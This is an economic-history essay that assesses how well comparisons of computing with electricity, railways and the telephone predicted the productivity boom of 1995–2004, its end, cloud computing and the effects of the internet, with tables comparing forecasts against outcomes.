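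Triplett argued that this difference changed the order in which people adopted the two technologies. Mills beside streams kept their water wheels because water power remained cheaper, so electricity went first to factories without access to water power and replaced older power sources only after a long lag. Computers began by replacing existing equipment, such as calculating machines and punched-card sorters, which soon disappeared. As computing became cheaper, people used it for tasks of lower and lower value. Triplett recalled that as a graduate student he took his cards to the computer centre and waited for the machine, whereas the computer now on his desk sat idle until he needed it. If the most valuable uses came first, there is less reason to expect the biggest gains after a long delay.

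David replied with figures on the speed of adoption. Electricity's share of factory power took 25 years to go from 0.5 to 38 per cent, while the computer's share of equipment services took only 18 years, from 1979 to 1997. He thought this comparison unfair because the computer figures, unlike the horsepower figures, allow for improving quality. He preferred to use the share of power supplied by the motors that drove tools and machinery on the factory floor. That share grew by 26.2 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914, and the computer's share grew by 26.4 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997.

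The match is less exact than it looks, because David extrapolated his 1997 figure from 1990–92. The computer's share grew by about 31 per cent a year up to 1992, the last year with an estimate. It rose about 33-fold in the 13 years to 1992, and the motors' share took 15 years to rise as much. The speeds are still close enough to answer critics who assumed that computers were spreading far faster than motors had.

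David was less convincing on prices. Daniel Sichel had estimated that the price of computer services, including software, fell 7.9 per cent a year in 1987–93, and that the price of electricity fell 7.0 per cent a year in 1899–1948. David thought it odd to compare six years with fifty, so he used 1892–1902, the decade when electricity was as old as the microprocessor was in 1987–93. Electricity prices fell by only 1.3 per cent a year in that decade, so on his preferred figures computing was getting cheaper about six times as fast as electricity had at the same age. He pointed out that electricity's price fell much faster in the next two decades.

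Triplett thought Sichel's series understated the fall in computer prices. David answered that bigger programs used up much of the computers' extra speed. His more important reply was that price doesn't settle the matter, because the pace of such a shift depends on how hard it is to change the rest of the production system. This weakens Triplett's objection, but it also makes the comparison less useful for forecasting, because nobody can tell from the history of factories how hard it is to reorganise offices.

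The two also disagreed about whether official statistics were missing more of the gains than before. Triplett noted that the average American grocery store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994, so variety had grown faster before the productivity slowdown than during it. David replied that the speed at which new products replaced old ones mattered more, because price indexes miss the steep price falls early in a product's life. Assuming that the average supermarket stocked half of all new products, he estimated that they rose from about 9 to 46 per cent of its stock between 1975 and 1992. That could account for some of the slowdown, but he did not think mismeasurement explained all of it. He calculated that the shift towards services whose output is hard to measure accounted for at most 12 per cent of the slowdown.

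### What others expected

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve and one of the optimists, told a House of Representatives committee in July 1996 that the country was living through one of those "rare, perhaps once-in-a-century events". He credited the transistor, the integrated circuit and the computers and telecommunications that followed. Figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics released in 1998 gave this view little support, showing that labour productivity had grown by only 0.83 per cent a year in 1988–96, half a point slower than in 1972–88. Greenspan was right about the direction, and he said so within a year of the start of the boom, but he gave no growth rate or end date to check.

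The economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt were much gloomier. In *Waiting for Godot*, a Princeton paper of May 1997, they accepted that information technology might raise TFP growth in the long run, but found the long run uncomfortably vague as a guide to economic policy. They warned that "we may be condemned to an extended period of transition" in which the growing pains change but do not go away. The boom had begun about eighteen months earlier. They started from a premise close to David's, that the transition would be long and painful, but drew a far less hopeful conclusion.

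Sichel's explanation, that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much, held up well for the years it covered. Triplett reports that when Sichel and Stephen Oliner assumed computers earned much more than other equipment, computers' estimated contribution to growth rose only from about 0.2 percentage points a year to 0.3 or 0.4. But a small share can grow, and the contribution from using information technology more than doubled between 1991–95 and 1996–2001, so anyone who used the small-share argument to forecast the next decade would have expected too little.

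Robert Gordon (2000), an economist at Northwestern University, was still sceptical in September 2000. One of his reasons was that much internet activity at work, such as trading shares during the day, was consumption on the job. He also estimated that the business cycle accounted for about 0.5 points of the 1.3-percentage-point acceleration in productivity growth since 1995. Outside durable-goods manufacturing, which includes computers, the acceleration was smaller, and he attributed about three-quarters of it to the cycle. Jorgenson and Stiroh thought his cyclical correction was too large. Productivity kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession and until 2004, which supports their view.

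### Scoring the comparison

Triplett read David as predicting that computers would follow "the same protracted course as electricity", and noted that the idea had spread very widely in the popular press. David rejected that reading in 2000. He wrote that saying in 1989–90 that it was perhaps too soon to be disappointed was "not at all the same thing as predicting" a productivity surge. He added that close numerical similarities between the two histories were probably coincidences, a warning that also applies to his own figures of 26.2 and 26.4 per cent.

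The 1989 version of Paul David's paper had already cautioned against taking the analogy very literally. It described such transitions as contingent, meaning that they depend on choices people have yet to make. David was no more certain in 2000, when he called himself a cautious optimist. He thought TFP growth might well recover strongly if firms and governments coordinated new technology with reorganisation and training. He also warned that no market mechanism guaranteed this, and that money spent on approaches that led nowhere could outweigh the gains.

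The table therefore scores the popular version of David's 1990 argument, in which a forecaster expects computing to repeat what electricity did, rather than the argument itself.

| Claim | Forecast read off electricity | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Productivity growth speeds up | It did | Right |
| Timing | Boom starts between 2005 and 2011 | It started at the end of 1995 | About 10 to 15 years late |
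| Size | Contribution of 0.6 to 1.0 points a year | Information technology's contribution rose by about 0.9 points | Roughly right, but only in hindsight |
| Duration | About ten years | About nine years | Right, perhaps by luck |

The forecast date depends on which points in the two histories the forecaster matches. Computers in 1985 had about the same share as electricity in 1899, and the electricity boom started 20 years later, which would put the computer boom in 2005. Matching 1990 with 1900 gives 2009, and matching the first microprocessor with Edison's lamp gives 2011. All three dates fall in or just before the years when American productivity growth was slow again.

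Saying that the comparison predicted the size of the computer boom gives it too much credit. Crafts did not publish his estimate of electricity's contribution to the whole economy until 2001, so nobody could have used it in 1990. A forecaster at that time would more likely have looked at the jump of more than four percentage points in manufacturing TFP growth and expected far too much. The two booms lasted about as long, but the 1920s surge ended with the Depression, and nothing about electric motors explains why the computer boom should have had a similar length.

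A forecaster could have done better by assuming that productivity growth would peak when adoption was halfway to its ceiling, as with electricity, but using the computer's own speed of adoption. The computer's share of equipment services rose from 13.8 per cent in 1990 to 18.4 per cent in 1992. If that share had followed a logistic curve towards 100 per cent, productivity growth would have peaked around 2002. If computers could never supply more than half of all equipment services, which is more plausible because firms also need lorries and lathes, the peak would have come around 1995. Both dates fall within the boom or at its edge, and are far better than 2005 or 2011. They still assume that computers would save money, which was the point in dispute. David had these figures in 2000 but drew no date from them.

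### Reorganisation or cheaper chips?

The popular forecast might still have been right about the boom but wrong about its cause. David's history was about how firms reorganised their work. If similar reorganisation had driven the boom, TFP should have accelerated in the industries that use computers. If cheaper chips had driven it, the gains should have come from the industries that make computers and from firms buying far more of them.

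The evidence up to 2001 favours advances in chips as the explanation for the boom. In Oliner and Sichel's growth accounts, information technology explains the whole acceleration in productivity. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* describes a consensus that information technology was the foundation of the American recovery, with falling chip prices making computers and telecommunications equipment cheaper. Productivity in computer making had been rising quickly well before the boom. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, puts the industry's total factor productivity growth at nearly 3 per cent a year in the 1980s, and finds no clear evidence of similar gains in the services that bought most of the computers.

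The boom also differed from that of the 1920s in its use of capital. Electrified factories needed less capital per unit of output, whereas firms in the late 1990s raised output per hour largely by using much more equipment per hour. Triplett had objected that computers differed from electricity in how steeply their prices fell, and that fall is probably the main reason the boom came so much earlier than the timing of electrification suggested.

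In January 2000, David described offices where firms had added personal computers to their mainframes, often using them as little more than terminals, and had left the work organised much as before. He compared them to the factories that installed electric motors but kept their shafts and belts. He expected the larger gains to come later, from networks linking whole companies, hand-held devices built for particular jobs, automatic ordering and invoicing between firms, and working from home. The boom was already four years old, so on his account it had begun before most of the reorganisation that was supposed to produce it.

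The evidence for reorganisation comes mainly from studies of individual firms. Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and others found that large companies seemed to earn much higher returns on computers than on other equipment. Most of that excess disappeared when researchers counted the companies' investment in training, skilled staff and new ways of working. A study of French manufacturers by Nathalie Greenan and Jacques Mairesse found a similar result after accounting for workforce quality. These findings suggest computers brought the highest returns in firms that changed how they worked. They can't show how much such changes added to national growth, partly because the national accounts record the cost of reorganising a business but not the asset it creates.

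Reorganisation may have mattered more towards the end of the boom. Information technology explains a smaller share of the acceleration in productivity over 1995–2004 than it does up to 2001. If the two sets of estimates are comparable, most of the gains from other sources must have come after 2001. Those gains would include the effects of better-organised work, but also improvements that had nothing to do with computers.

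## What did the same comparisons predict for the years after 2000?

Most forecasters in the early 2000s expected fast productivity growth to continue for about another ten years, but it ended around 2004. Of the four claims a forecast can make, the one about duration failed most often. Forecasters who relied on the comparison with electricity made this mistake, and so did those who used growth models without historical comparisons. In the 2010s, economists who compared computing with electricity said a second boom was possible, but none had arrived by 2019.

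### DeLong's ten good years

In 2002 the Berkeley economist Bradford DeLong considered whether the next decade would look more like the late 1990s or the 1980s. In *Productivity Growth in the 2000s* (DeLong 2003), he bet that for the next ten years or so labour productivity would grow at least as fast as it had since 1995, which was 2.8 per cent a year.

DeLong started from a growth model, in which the price of information technology falls at a constant rate π. In the long run, labour productivity grows at the rate

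$$g=\frac{a}{1-s_r-s_i}+\frac{s_i\,\pi}{1-s_r-s_i}+X_i\,\pi$$

Here *a* is TFP growth in the rest of the economy, *s_i* and *s_r* are the shares of income earned by information technology and by other capital, and *X_i* is the share of GDP spent on information technology. The middle term measures the gain from using cheaper equipment, and the last term measures the gain from making it more cheaply. DeLong set *s_i* at 7 per cent, *s_r* at 33, *X_i* at 6 and π at 10, which makes the two technology terms 1.2 and 0.6 percentage points. Together they come to 1.8 points, more than the whole acceleration of the late 1990s.

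He concluded that growth could return to its 1980s rate only if the return on information technology fell almost to zero, its share of spending collapsed or its technical progress slowed drastically. The forecast depends heavily on the rate of technical progress, π, because halving it to 5 per cent also halves the growth boost, to 0.9 points.

DeLong then gave four reasons why growth might be even faster than the model implied:

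- Demand for information technology was elastic, so its share of spending would rise as prices fell. He simulated an industry that starts with 2 per cent of spending and improves 5 points a year faster than the rest of the economy for forty years. With a price elasticity of 0.5, the industry shrinks to 0.7 per cent of spending and TFP ends up about 2.5 per cent higher than without it. With an elasticity of 4, it grows to 89 per cent of spending and TFP ends up 113 per cent higher.
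- The share of income earned by information technology had been rising for forty years, and he thought it would be surprising if that suddenly stopped.
- Firms had lost output while installing so much new equipment. Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Matthew Shapiro estimated that this had held growth in the late 1990s about half a point a year below its underlying trend.
- Paul David had argued that general-purpose technologies raise productivity in two stages. Capital deepening comes first. Once nearly everyone has the technology, people learn to use it well, and TFP then grows rapidly for a long time.

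Only David's pattern is a forecast by analogy, and DeLong treated it as a bonus. He did not expect all four reasons to hold, but he thought it highly unlikely that none would.

The one risk DeLong saw was that governments would fail to write suitable rules for the new economy, such as those on intellectual property. He based this on the history of mass production. The Chicago meatpacker Swift could undercut Boston's butchers by a third, but only if Massachusetts could not require live inspection of every animal within the state. DeLong thought America led because its law had adapted to mass production, while European law largely had not.

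Boyan Jovanovic, in a comment printed with DeLong's paper, drew more directly on the comparison with electricity. He compared the mainframe to the factory's overhead shafts and the personal computer to the motor on each machine. Each switch had brought a period of high productivity growth, and he hoped the country was in the middle of one or soon would be. The curves he fitted to prices imply that each doubling of sales cut the price of computers by about 35 per cent, electricity by about 22 per cent and motor vehicles by about 13 per cent. Based on computer prices alone, he expected productivity growth to stay well above its twentieth-century average for a while.

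### Other forecasts, and Gordon's doubts

Several growth accountants published projections that did not use comparisons with electricity or steam, which makes them a useful benchmark. In *Projecting Productivity Growth*, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2002) expected labour productivity to grow by 2.2 per cent a year over the next decade, within a range of 1.3 to 2.9 per cent. In *Information Technology and Productivity*, Oliner and Sichel (2002) put sustainable growth at between 2 and about 2¾ per cent.

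Using data up to 2003, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh raised their forecast of productivity growth to 2.6 per cent in *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?*, just as the boom was ending. Around 2007 Jorgenson and colleagues still expected about 2.5 per cent, although they recognised that information technology had mattered less since the dot-com crash of 2000.

Robert Gordon was the best-known sceptic. By 2002 he had reduced his estimate of the business cycle's part in the acceleration to 0.4 percentage points and accepted that information technology explained the rest. But he stressed that there had been little or no speed-up in TFP outside the making of high-tech equipment. At the conference where DeLong presented his paper, Gordon argued that cheaper chips would not be enough, because somebody also had to invent uses valuable enough to absorb the extra computing power.

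Gordon also compared computers with electricity, but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article* (2016), he summarised his book's argument that American TFP had grown only about a third as fast since 1970 as between 1920 and 1970, because electricity and the internal combustion engine had transformed both work and home life in the earlier period. On this reading, computers are the same kind of technology as electricity but much less powerful. The same analogy can therefore support optimism or pessimism, depending on whether the forecaster assumes that the two technologies are equally powerful.

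The table compares these forecasts with growth of about 3 per cent a year up to 2004 and about 1.5 per cent afterwards. The growth figures come from *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013), which has estimates up to 2012, and *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026), which covers the 2010s. The first paper also collects the forecasts for 2007 and 2013 by other economists.

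| Forecast | Rate per year | Up to 2004 | After 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong, 2002 | 2.8 per cent or more | About right | At least 1.3 points too high |
| Oliner and Sichel, 2002 | 2 to 2¾ | Too low | 0.5 to 1.2 too high |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, 2002 | 2.2 | Too low | 0.7 too high |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, data to 2003 | 2.6 | Too low | 1.1 too high |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, about 2007 | 2.5 | – | 1.0 too high |
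| Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007 | 2.3 | – | 0.8 too high |
| Gordon, 2007 | 2.0 | – | 0.5 too high |
| Byrne and colleagues, 2013 | 1.8 | – | 0.3 too high |
| Gordon, 2013 | 1.75 | – | 0.2 to 0.3 too high |

The forecasts cover slightly different parts of the economy, so differences of a tenth or two of a percentage point mean little. Averaging over the whole decade would make the 2002 forecasts look more accurate than they were, because two fast years followed by eight slow ones average a little under 1.9 per cent a year. The Jorgenson group's forecast of 2.2 per cent would look quite good, even though it was too low for the first two years and too high for the other eight.

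In the table, Gordon, the pessimist, came closest in 2007 but was still half a point too high. DeLong's forecast was the least accurate, but he hadn't relied mainly on electricity, and the economists who never mentioned it also expected the fast growth to last. They misjudged the rate of growth after 2004 because they had misjudged how long the fast growth would last.

Many of these forecasters gave much weight to the most recent growth rate, which is a poor guide to later growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) compares average American labour productivity growth in each ten-year period since 1948 with growth in the following ten years. One extra percentage point in one period went with less than 0.1 extra points in the next, and the earlier rate explained under 1 per cent of the variation in the later one. The paper's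 equation predicts growth of about 2.2 per cent for a decade that follows one of 2.8 per cent. Nobody could have used this equation in 2002, since it relies on data up to 2016, but it shows how little growth in the late 1990s helped to predict growth in the 2000s.

### Why the boom ended

Byrne and colleagues broke down labour productivity growth by source in all three periods, in percentage points a year. The second-to-last row combines other capital, workers' skills, and adjustments for the business cycle and installation costs.

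| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of information technology | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Production of information technology | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| TFP in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Everything else | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

Growth fell by 1.5 points after 2004. Information technology accounted for 0.86 points of the decline and total factor productivity in the rest of business for another 0.84, while small improvements in other sources partly offset these losses.

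The row for TFP in the rest of business is the best test of DeLong's fourth reason, because David's second stage should appear there. TFP growth in those industries did surge, but for about nine years rather than the long period DeLong had described, and then almost disappeared. At the time, economists disagreed about whether the second stage had begun. The Chicago Fed (2003) collected four estimates of how much TFP growth had accelerated outside the technology industries, and they ranged from 0.06 to 1.08 percentage points a year.

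Basu, commenting on DeLong's paper, reported that the technology industries contributed only 0.3 points of a 1.9-point acceleration in technical change during the 1990s. He liked the explanation that other industries were learning to use computers, but when he tested whether their gains followed earlier progress in information technology, he found no strong or stable relationship.

DeLong's model assumed that the country buying cheaper computers also made them. But after 2000, as manufacturing moved abroad, American output of computers, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70 per cent as a share of business output. A country that imports computers still benefits from using them but loses much of the gain from making them, which DeLong put at 0.6 of the 1.8 points.

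It is less clear whether technical progress slowed, as DeLong's conditions required. The official price index for microprocessors fell by about 50 per cent a year from the late 1990s to 2007 but hardly at all in 2012. Byrne and colleagues thought that index was wrong, because Intel had stopped cutting list prices on old chips when better ones came out. Using launch prices adjusted for performance, they estimated a fall of 36 per cent a year in 2006–11. The industry also kept shrinking chip components at close to its old pace. If they are right, the boom ended even though the technology kept improving quickly, which DeLong had not expected.

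John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argued that the boom was exceptional and needed more explanation than its end did. He dated the slowdown to before the recession that began in December 2007, so the financial crisis could not have started it. He also used industry and state data to reject the idea that the housing and finance bubbles had produced the boom. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. Fernald concluded that these industries had nearly a decade of unusual gains from computers and then returned to normal growth, at about the 1973–95 rate. This fits the growth accounts well but does not explain why the gains lasted nine years.

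Other economists suspected that statisticians were missing the value of smartphones, social networks and free online services. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) calculated that American output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person, without the slowdown. The largest estimate he found of the internet's unmeasured benefits was about a third of that. For mismeasurement to explain the whole gap, labour productivity in the digital industries would have had to rise by 363 per cent in eleven years. Productivity also had not slowed more in countries that relied more on information technology. Measurement errors could therefore explain a small part of the slowdown, but probably not most of it.

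Another possible explanation is that ideas began to spread less well between firms. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found that the most productive firms in each industry worldwide kept improving at their old pace during the 2000s, while most others slowed. Syverson thought something had blocked the spread of the best methods, but it wasn't clear what. This would weaken forecasts based on electricity, since David's second stage assumes that most firms eventually learn.

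The cause of the productivity slowdown is still unsettled. *De-industrialization and the Great Productivity Slowdown* (Fisher, 2025) notes that economists have reached no consensus and attributes most of the slowdown across rich countries to the long shift out of manufacturing. The fiftieth issue of the International Productivity Monitor (2026) includes two new studies of the slowdown in American manufacturing, one by Gordon and Kenneth Ryu on whether imports caused it.

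### A second wave, eighty years on

By 2013 economists were arguing about whether the boom would return. Gordon wrote that year that the dot-com revival had ended, with growth down to 1.47 per cent a year over the previous eight years. He had also claimed that innovation in electronic commerce was largely complete by 2005. A commentary in The Moscow Times, *Rumors of the End of U.S. Growth Exaggerated* (2013), used railways and electrification to argue that the main benefits of information technology were still to come, and objected that the rise of online shopping was far from over.

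The commentator was right about shopping. Online sales were 0.2 per cent of American retail in 1999 and still just under 10 per cent nearly two decades later. But Gordon was right about productivity, which grew slowly throughout those years.

The most striking use of history came from Chad Syverson. Syverson (2013), in *Will History Repeat Itself?*, laid American labour productivity in the computer era over its path during electrification. The slowdown after 2004 had come at about the same stage as the one between electricity's two waves of growth. In an updated version of the chart, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson matched 1995 with 1915 and added the internal combustion engine to electricity under the name "portable power". That puts every date in the computer era exactly eighty years after its counterpart:

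| Portable power | Productivity growth | Matching years for computing | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1915 | Slow | 1970–95 | Slow |
| 1915–24 | Fast | 1995–2004 | Fast |
| 1924–32 | Slow | 2004–12 | Slow |
| 1933–40 | 2.7 per cent a year | 2013–20 | About 1.5 per cent a year up to 2019 |

Syverson already knew the first three matches when he made the original comparison, so only the last row tests it. If history had repeated itself on schedule, growth would have picked up in 2013, the year he published, but it stayed slow until the pandemic. Matching the dates in other reasonable ways would have done no better. If 1995 is matched with 1919, the start of the decade that David and Wright single out, the second acceleration should have begun in 2009.

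Syverson claimed only that a second wave was possible. In his 2016 paper on manufacturing he wrote that the earlier pattern was not "inherently predictive" of future gains from information technology, and the 2019 chapter repeats that it guarantees nothing. His claim rests on a single earlier case, and part of the growth after 1933 may have been recovery from the Depression. The slow years after 2013 refute the forecast that a reader might take from the chart, but they can't refute Syverson's claim because, like David's argument about the dynamo, it gives no date.

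Byrne and colleagues, whose article Syverson was commenting on, projected productivity growth of 1.8 per cent a year, though plausible inputs to their model gave anything from 0.9 to 2.8 per cent. In a more hopeful case, chip prices fell 6 percentage points a year faster, innovation sped up in the rest of the economy, and growth reached about 2.5 per cent. They concluded that the revolution was not over, but warned that "productivity growth is extremely hard to predict" and that almost all analysts had missed its major shifts. Actual growth through 2019 was about 1.5 per cent a year, slightly below their main projection and about one percentage point below the hopeful one.

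### Perez and the missing golden age

The economist Carlota Perez had a more elaborate theory of how history repeats itself. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she described five great surges of development since the Industrial Revolution, each lasting about half a century. She dated their beginnings to Richard Arkwright's cotton mill of 1771, the *Rocket* locomotive of 1829, Andrew Carnegie's steelworks of 1875, Ford's Model T of 1908 and Intel's microprocessor of 1971.

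In her model, every surge follows the same sequence. Investors pour money into the new technology and its infrastructure until their enthusiasm creates a bubble, which bursts. At the turning point that follows, governments and firms change the rules so that finance serves production rather than speculation. The technology then spreads through the whole economy in a "golden age" of broad prosperity. For example, the British railway mania of the 1840s preceded the mid-Victorian boom, and the crash of 1929 preceded the long growth after the Second World War.

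Perez saw the internet crash of 2000 as the start of the fifth turning point. By her dates, the earlier turning points had lasted between two and about fourteen years, the longest in the United States after 1929. A forecaster who applied that range to the crash would have expected the golden age to start by about 2015. American productivity had still shown no sign of one by 2019.

Perez had said that the golden age would depend on political choices, and she later explained its absence on those grounds. In *The double bubble at the turn of the century* (2009), she argued that the internet bubble and the credit bubble that burst in 2007–08 were two parts of a single event. In her account, governments had not reined in finance after the first crash, so speculation had moved elsewhere. She later compared the following years with the 1930s and called for policies to steer investment towards environmentally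 sustainable growth, much as suburban building and military spending had supported demand for mass production after 1945.

That explanation may be correct, but it sets no limit on how long the turning point can last, because any delay in the golden age can be blamed on inadequate policy. Her theory predicts the order of events more firmly than their dates. The credit crash of 2008 complicates even the order, because the theory predicted a golden age after the crash of 2000, but another bubble followed instead.

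## What did comparisons with railways and electricity predict about the internet and cloud computing?

In the 1960s, people who compared computing with the electricity grid correctly predicted that customers would rent computing power over a wire from a few large suppliers, though several expected this decades too soon. People who compared the internet with Victorian railways correctly described how investors could lose fortunes on a network that the public went on using, but most of them wrote after the crash of 2000. Neither comparison helped much in predicting which companies would profit.

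### The computer utility

In the early 1960s engineers were developing time-sharing, which let many people use one large computer from distant terminals. This made the power station an obvious comparison. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) observed that electricity and computing can both serve almost any purpose, and expected "information utilities" to sell computing to homes, classrooms, offices and factories.

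He also saw where the comparison failed. Anyone could get electricity by flipping a switch, while computers were complicated and far from most users. An electric appliance has its job built in, whereas a computer does nearly all the work itself and needs a terminal only to pass information in and out. A customer also doesn't have to guide the supply of electricity, but someone using a computer directs it from moment to moment.

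Greenberger counted price in computing's favour, but falling prices turned out to be the weak point in his comparison with electricity. Three cents would run a large light bulb all night or buy about thirty thousand additions, and computing was getting cheaper while electricity rates had not changed for over twenty years. Factories bought power from central stations because it cost less than generating their own. After the microprocessor, computing became so cheap that offices and households bought their own machines and had much less reason to share one.

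Greenberger wrote in 1964 that, barring unforeseen obstacles, an online computing service "may be as commonplace by 2000 AD as telephone service is today". About four in five American households had a telephone then, and roughly four in ten had an internet connection in 2000. Most of those connected used the internet to fetch pages and messages, and did the rest of their computing on their own machines. Renting computing became common only after 2006, when Amazon began to sell storage and processing by the amount used.

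Other forecasters expected faster change. The economist Manley Irwin wrote in 1966 that data centres would sell computing to the general public within a decade, which was about thirty years too early. History of Computer Communications, an online history, also reports that General Electric expected three-quarters of all computers to support time-sharing by 1970, and that *Business Week* expected the market to grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion in five years. Douglas Parkhill's book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966) was more accurate. According to History of Information, it described several features of today's cloud computing, including capacity that expands with the customer's needs and the illusion of an unlimited supply.

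Greenberger thought computing might justify a regulated monopoly like the electricity company, because computation can't be stored, so a supplier needs enough machines for the busiest hour, and it also has to pay for very large programs. If the industry stayed private, he expected one or two giants to dominate it, perhaps founded by firms that were big users of computers. It did stay private, and three giants lead it. His guess about big users was a good one, since one of the three, Amazon, was a retailer. He was also right about shopping from home and instant credit checks, but wrong to think that using computers to monitor credit and markets might bring the United States close to stabilising its economy.

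The telephone was a better guide than electricity to how households would pay for the internet. In *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet* (2000), Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, noted that a 1905 investigation in New York had called unlimited local calls for a fixed fee financially unsound, yet most of the United States kept them throughout the century. In 1997 Americans spent 37 minutes a day on the phone, against 11 in France and Japan, though phone revenue was only a slightly larger share of GDP in the US. Odlyzko concluded that the internet would keep simple flat prices because even tiny charges for use put people off. This has largely held for home connections, but businesses renting computing usually pay for what they use, as they do for electricity.

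### Carr and the end of advantage

In *IT Doesn't Matter*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, the business writer Nicholas Carr (2003) compared information technology (IT) with railways and electric power. He argued that such technologies give early adopters an advantage only while the infrastructure is being built. Once the technology is cheap and everybody has it, it becomes a commodity input that companies need but can't use to beat competitors. The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article lists Mobil Oil, American Airlines and Federal Express among the companies that had once gained an advantage through IT.

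Carr compared computing with electricity in *The End of Corporate Computing*, on his site Rough Type, and in his book *The Big Switch* (2008). Just as factories had stopped generating their own power, he expected companies to stop running their own computers and buy the service from central suppliers. He was right, and fairly early, since Amazon's rental business was only two years old when the book came out. He also predicted that the change would cause more upheaval than the personal computer or the opening of the internet. There is little sign of that in the productivity statistics, as American productivity growth stayed slow while firms were moving to rented machines.

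His claim about competitive advantage was partly right. Storage, processing and data transmission did become commodities, and a new company can now rent the same machines as a bank. A vital input can also be a small industry. Coyle (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, notes that electricity generation is only about 2 per cent of British GDP.

Carr's broader conclusion, that IT would stop setting firms apart, fared worse. *Much ado about IT*, a reply to him, objected that IT was still improving at an unprecedented rate and was far more versatile than railways or electricity. The OECD economists found a widening gap between the best firms and the rest, which supports this objection, though it could have other causes. The success of companies such as Google is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carr was writing about firms that use IT, and Google sells it.

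His conclusion didn't follow from the history of electricity anyway, since the gains had gone to factories redesigned around a power supply that anyone could buy. The management writer Peter Drucker had drawn the better lesson 36 years earlier in *The Manager and the Moron* (1967), where he compared the computer to a power station and said that the money was in the appliances, motors and facilities that electricity made possible.

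### What the internet would add to growth

In the best-known forecast of the internet's economic effect, Krugman (1998) wrote in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's impact on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". Krugman, then an economist at MIT, had been rereading Herman Kahn's 1967 predictions for the year 2000. Krugman counted only about a third of the innovations that Kahn thought very likely as having arrived, so he assumed that enthusiasts were overestimating technology again.

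Krugman also argued that the internet's growth would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other. He was objecting to enthusiasts who measured a network's value by its number of possible connections. A network of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling its membership roughly quadruples that number. He was right that most of those pairs never communicate, but people join a network for the few connections they want, and the internet kept growing.

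Most of Krugman's other predictions in the column failed too. He expected productivity growth to drop sharply in 1998 and inflation to exceed 3 per cent in 1999. Econlib (2010) notes that productivity growth didn't fall, and that his forecast of higher raw material prices was the one that came true. He later told the fact-checking site Snopes that he had been trying to be provocative and "got it wrong".

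Krugman's remark about the fax machine is harder to judge than its reputation suggests, because nobody has cleanly separated the internet from computers in the growth accounts. In a 2025 newsletter, he put the gain from the whole technology surge of 1995–2005 at perhaps 10 per cent of GDP. Estimates by Byrne and colleagues fit this, since information technology's extra contribution over the nine years of the boom adds up to about 7 per cent and the entire acceleration to about 14 per cent. Even a modest part of that gain must be far more than the fax machine contributed. Krugman was nearly right on one point, perhaps by accident, since the fast growth was over by 2005.

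Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, estimated the internet's savings one industry at a time instead of using historical comparisons. Rivlin and Litan (2001), in *The Economy and the Internet*, describe how specialists did this for eight sectors. In health care, an insurance claim cost $10–15 to process on paper and $2–4 electronically, and might cost a few cents over the web. Andrew McAfee of Harvard started from the network-equipment maker Cisco, which reported savings of more than 5 per cent, and assumed that other manufacturers would save 1 to 2 per cent over five years.

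At a Federal Reserve conference in 2001, Rivlin reported that the internet could add a total of 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next five years, and called the figure a guess. Unlike most forecasts of the time, the estimate included a duration, because many of the gains would come only once.

Compared with the growth accounts, the forecast looks reasonable for the first few years. The surge in TFP outside the technology industries, where savings on paperwork and inventories should appear, was large enough to include such an effect. The surge ended after 2004, and no such effect is visible from then on, although growth might have been even slower without the internet. Coyle gives a higher figure, writing that the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. But Oliner and Sichel attribute roughly that much to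 the use of all information technology, so broadband alone can't have added it.

Joseph Bailey, the Brookings specialist on retailing, thought online sales were unlikely to pass 10 per cent of the total in the foreseeable future, and he was right for nearly two decades. He also expected them to have no significant effect on productivity.

### The railway mania

Parliament authorised more than 9,000 miles of new railway between 1844 and 1847, about four times the length of the British network open in 1844. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, estimates that private investors spent £44 million on building railways in 1847, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. Share prices fell 64 per cent between 1845 and 1849. The table combines figures from that paper and from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012).

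| | What investors expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of network | 20,000–30,000 miles by about 1850 | 6,621 miles in 1850, about 24,000 in the early 1920s |
| Total annual revenue | £60 million by 1850–52 | £15 million in 1852, £109 million in 1905 |
| Building cost per mile | About £20,000 | 50 to 100 per cent more |
| Annual revenue per mile, new lines | £2,000 or more | £1,000–1,500 |

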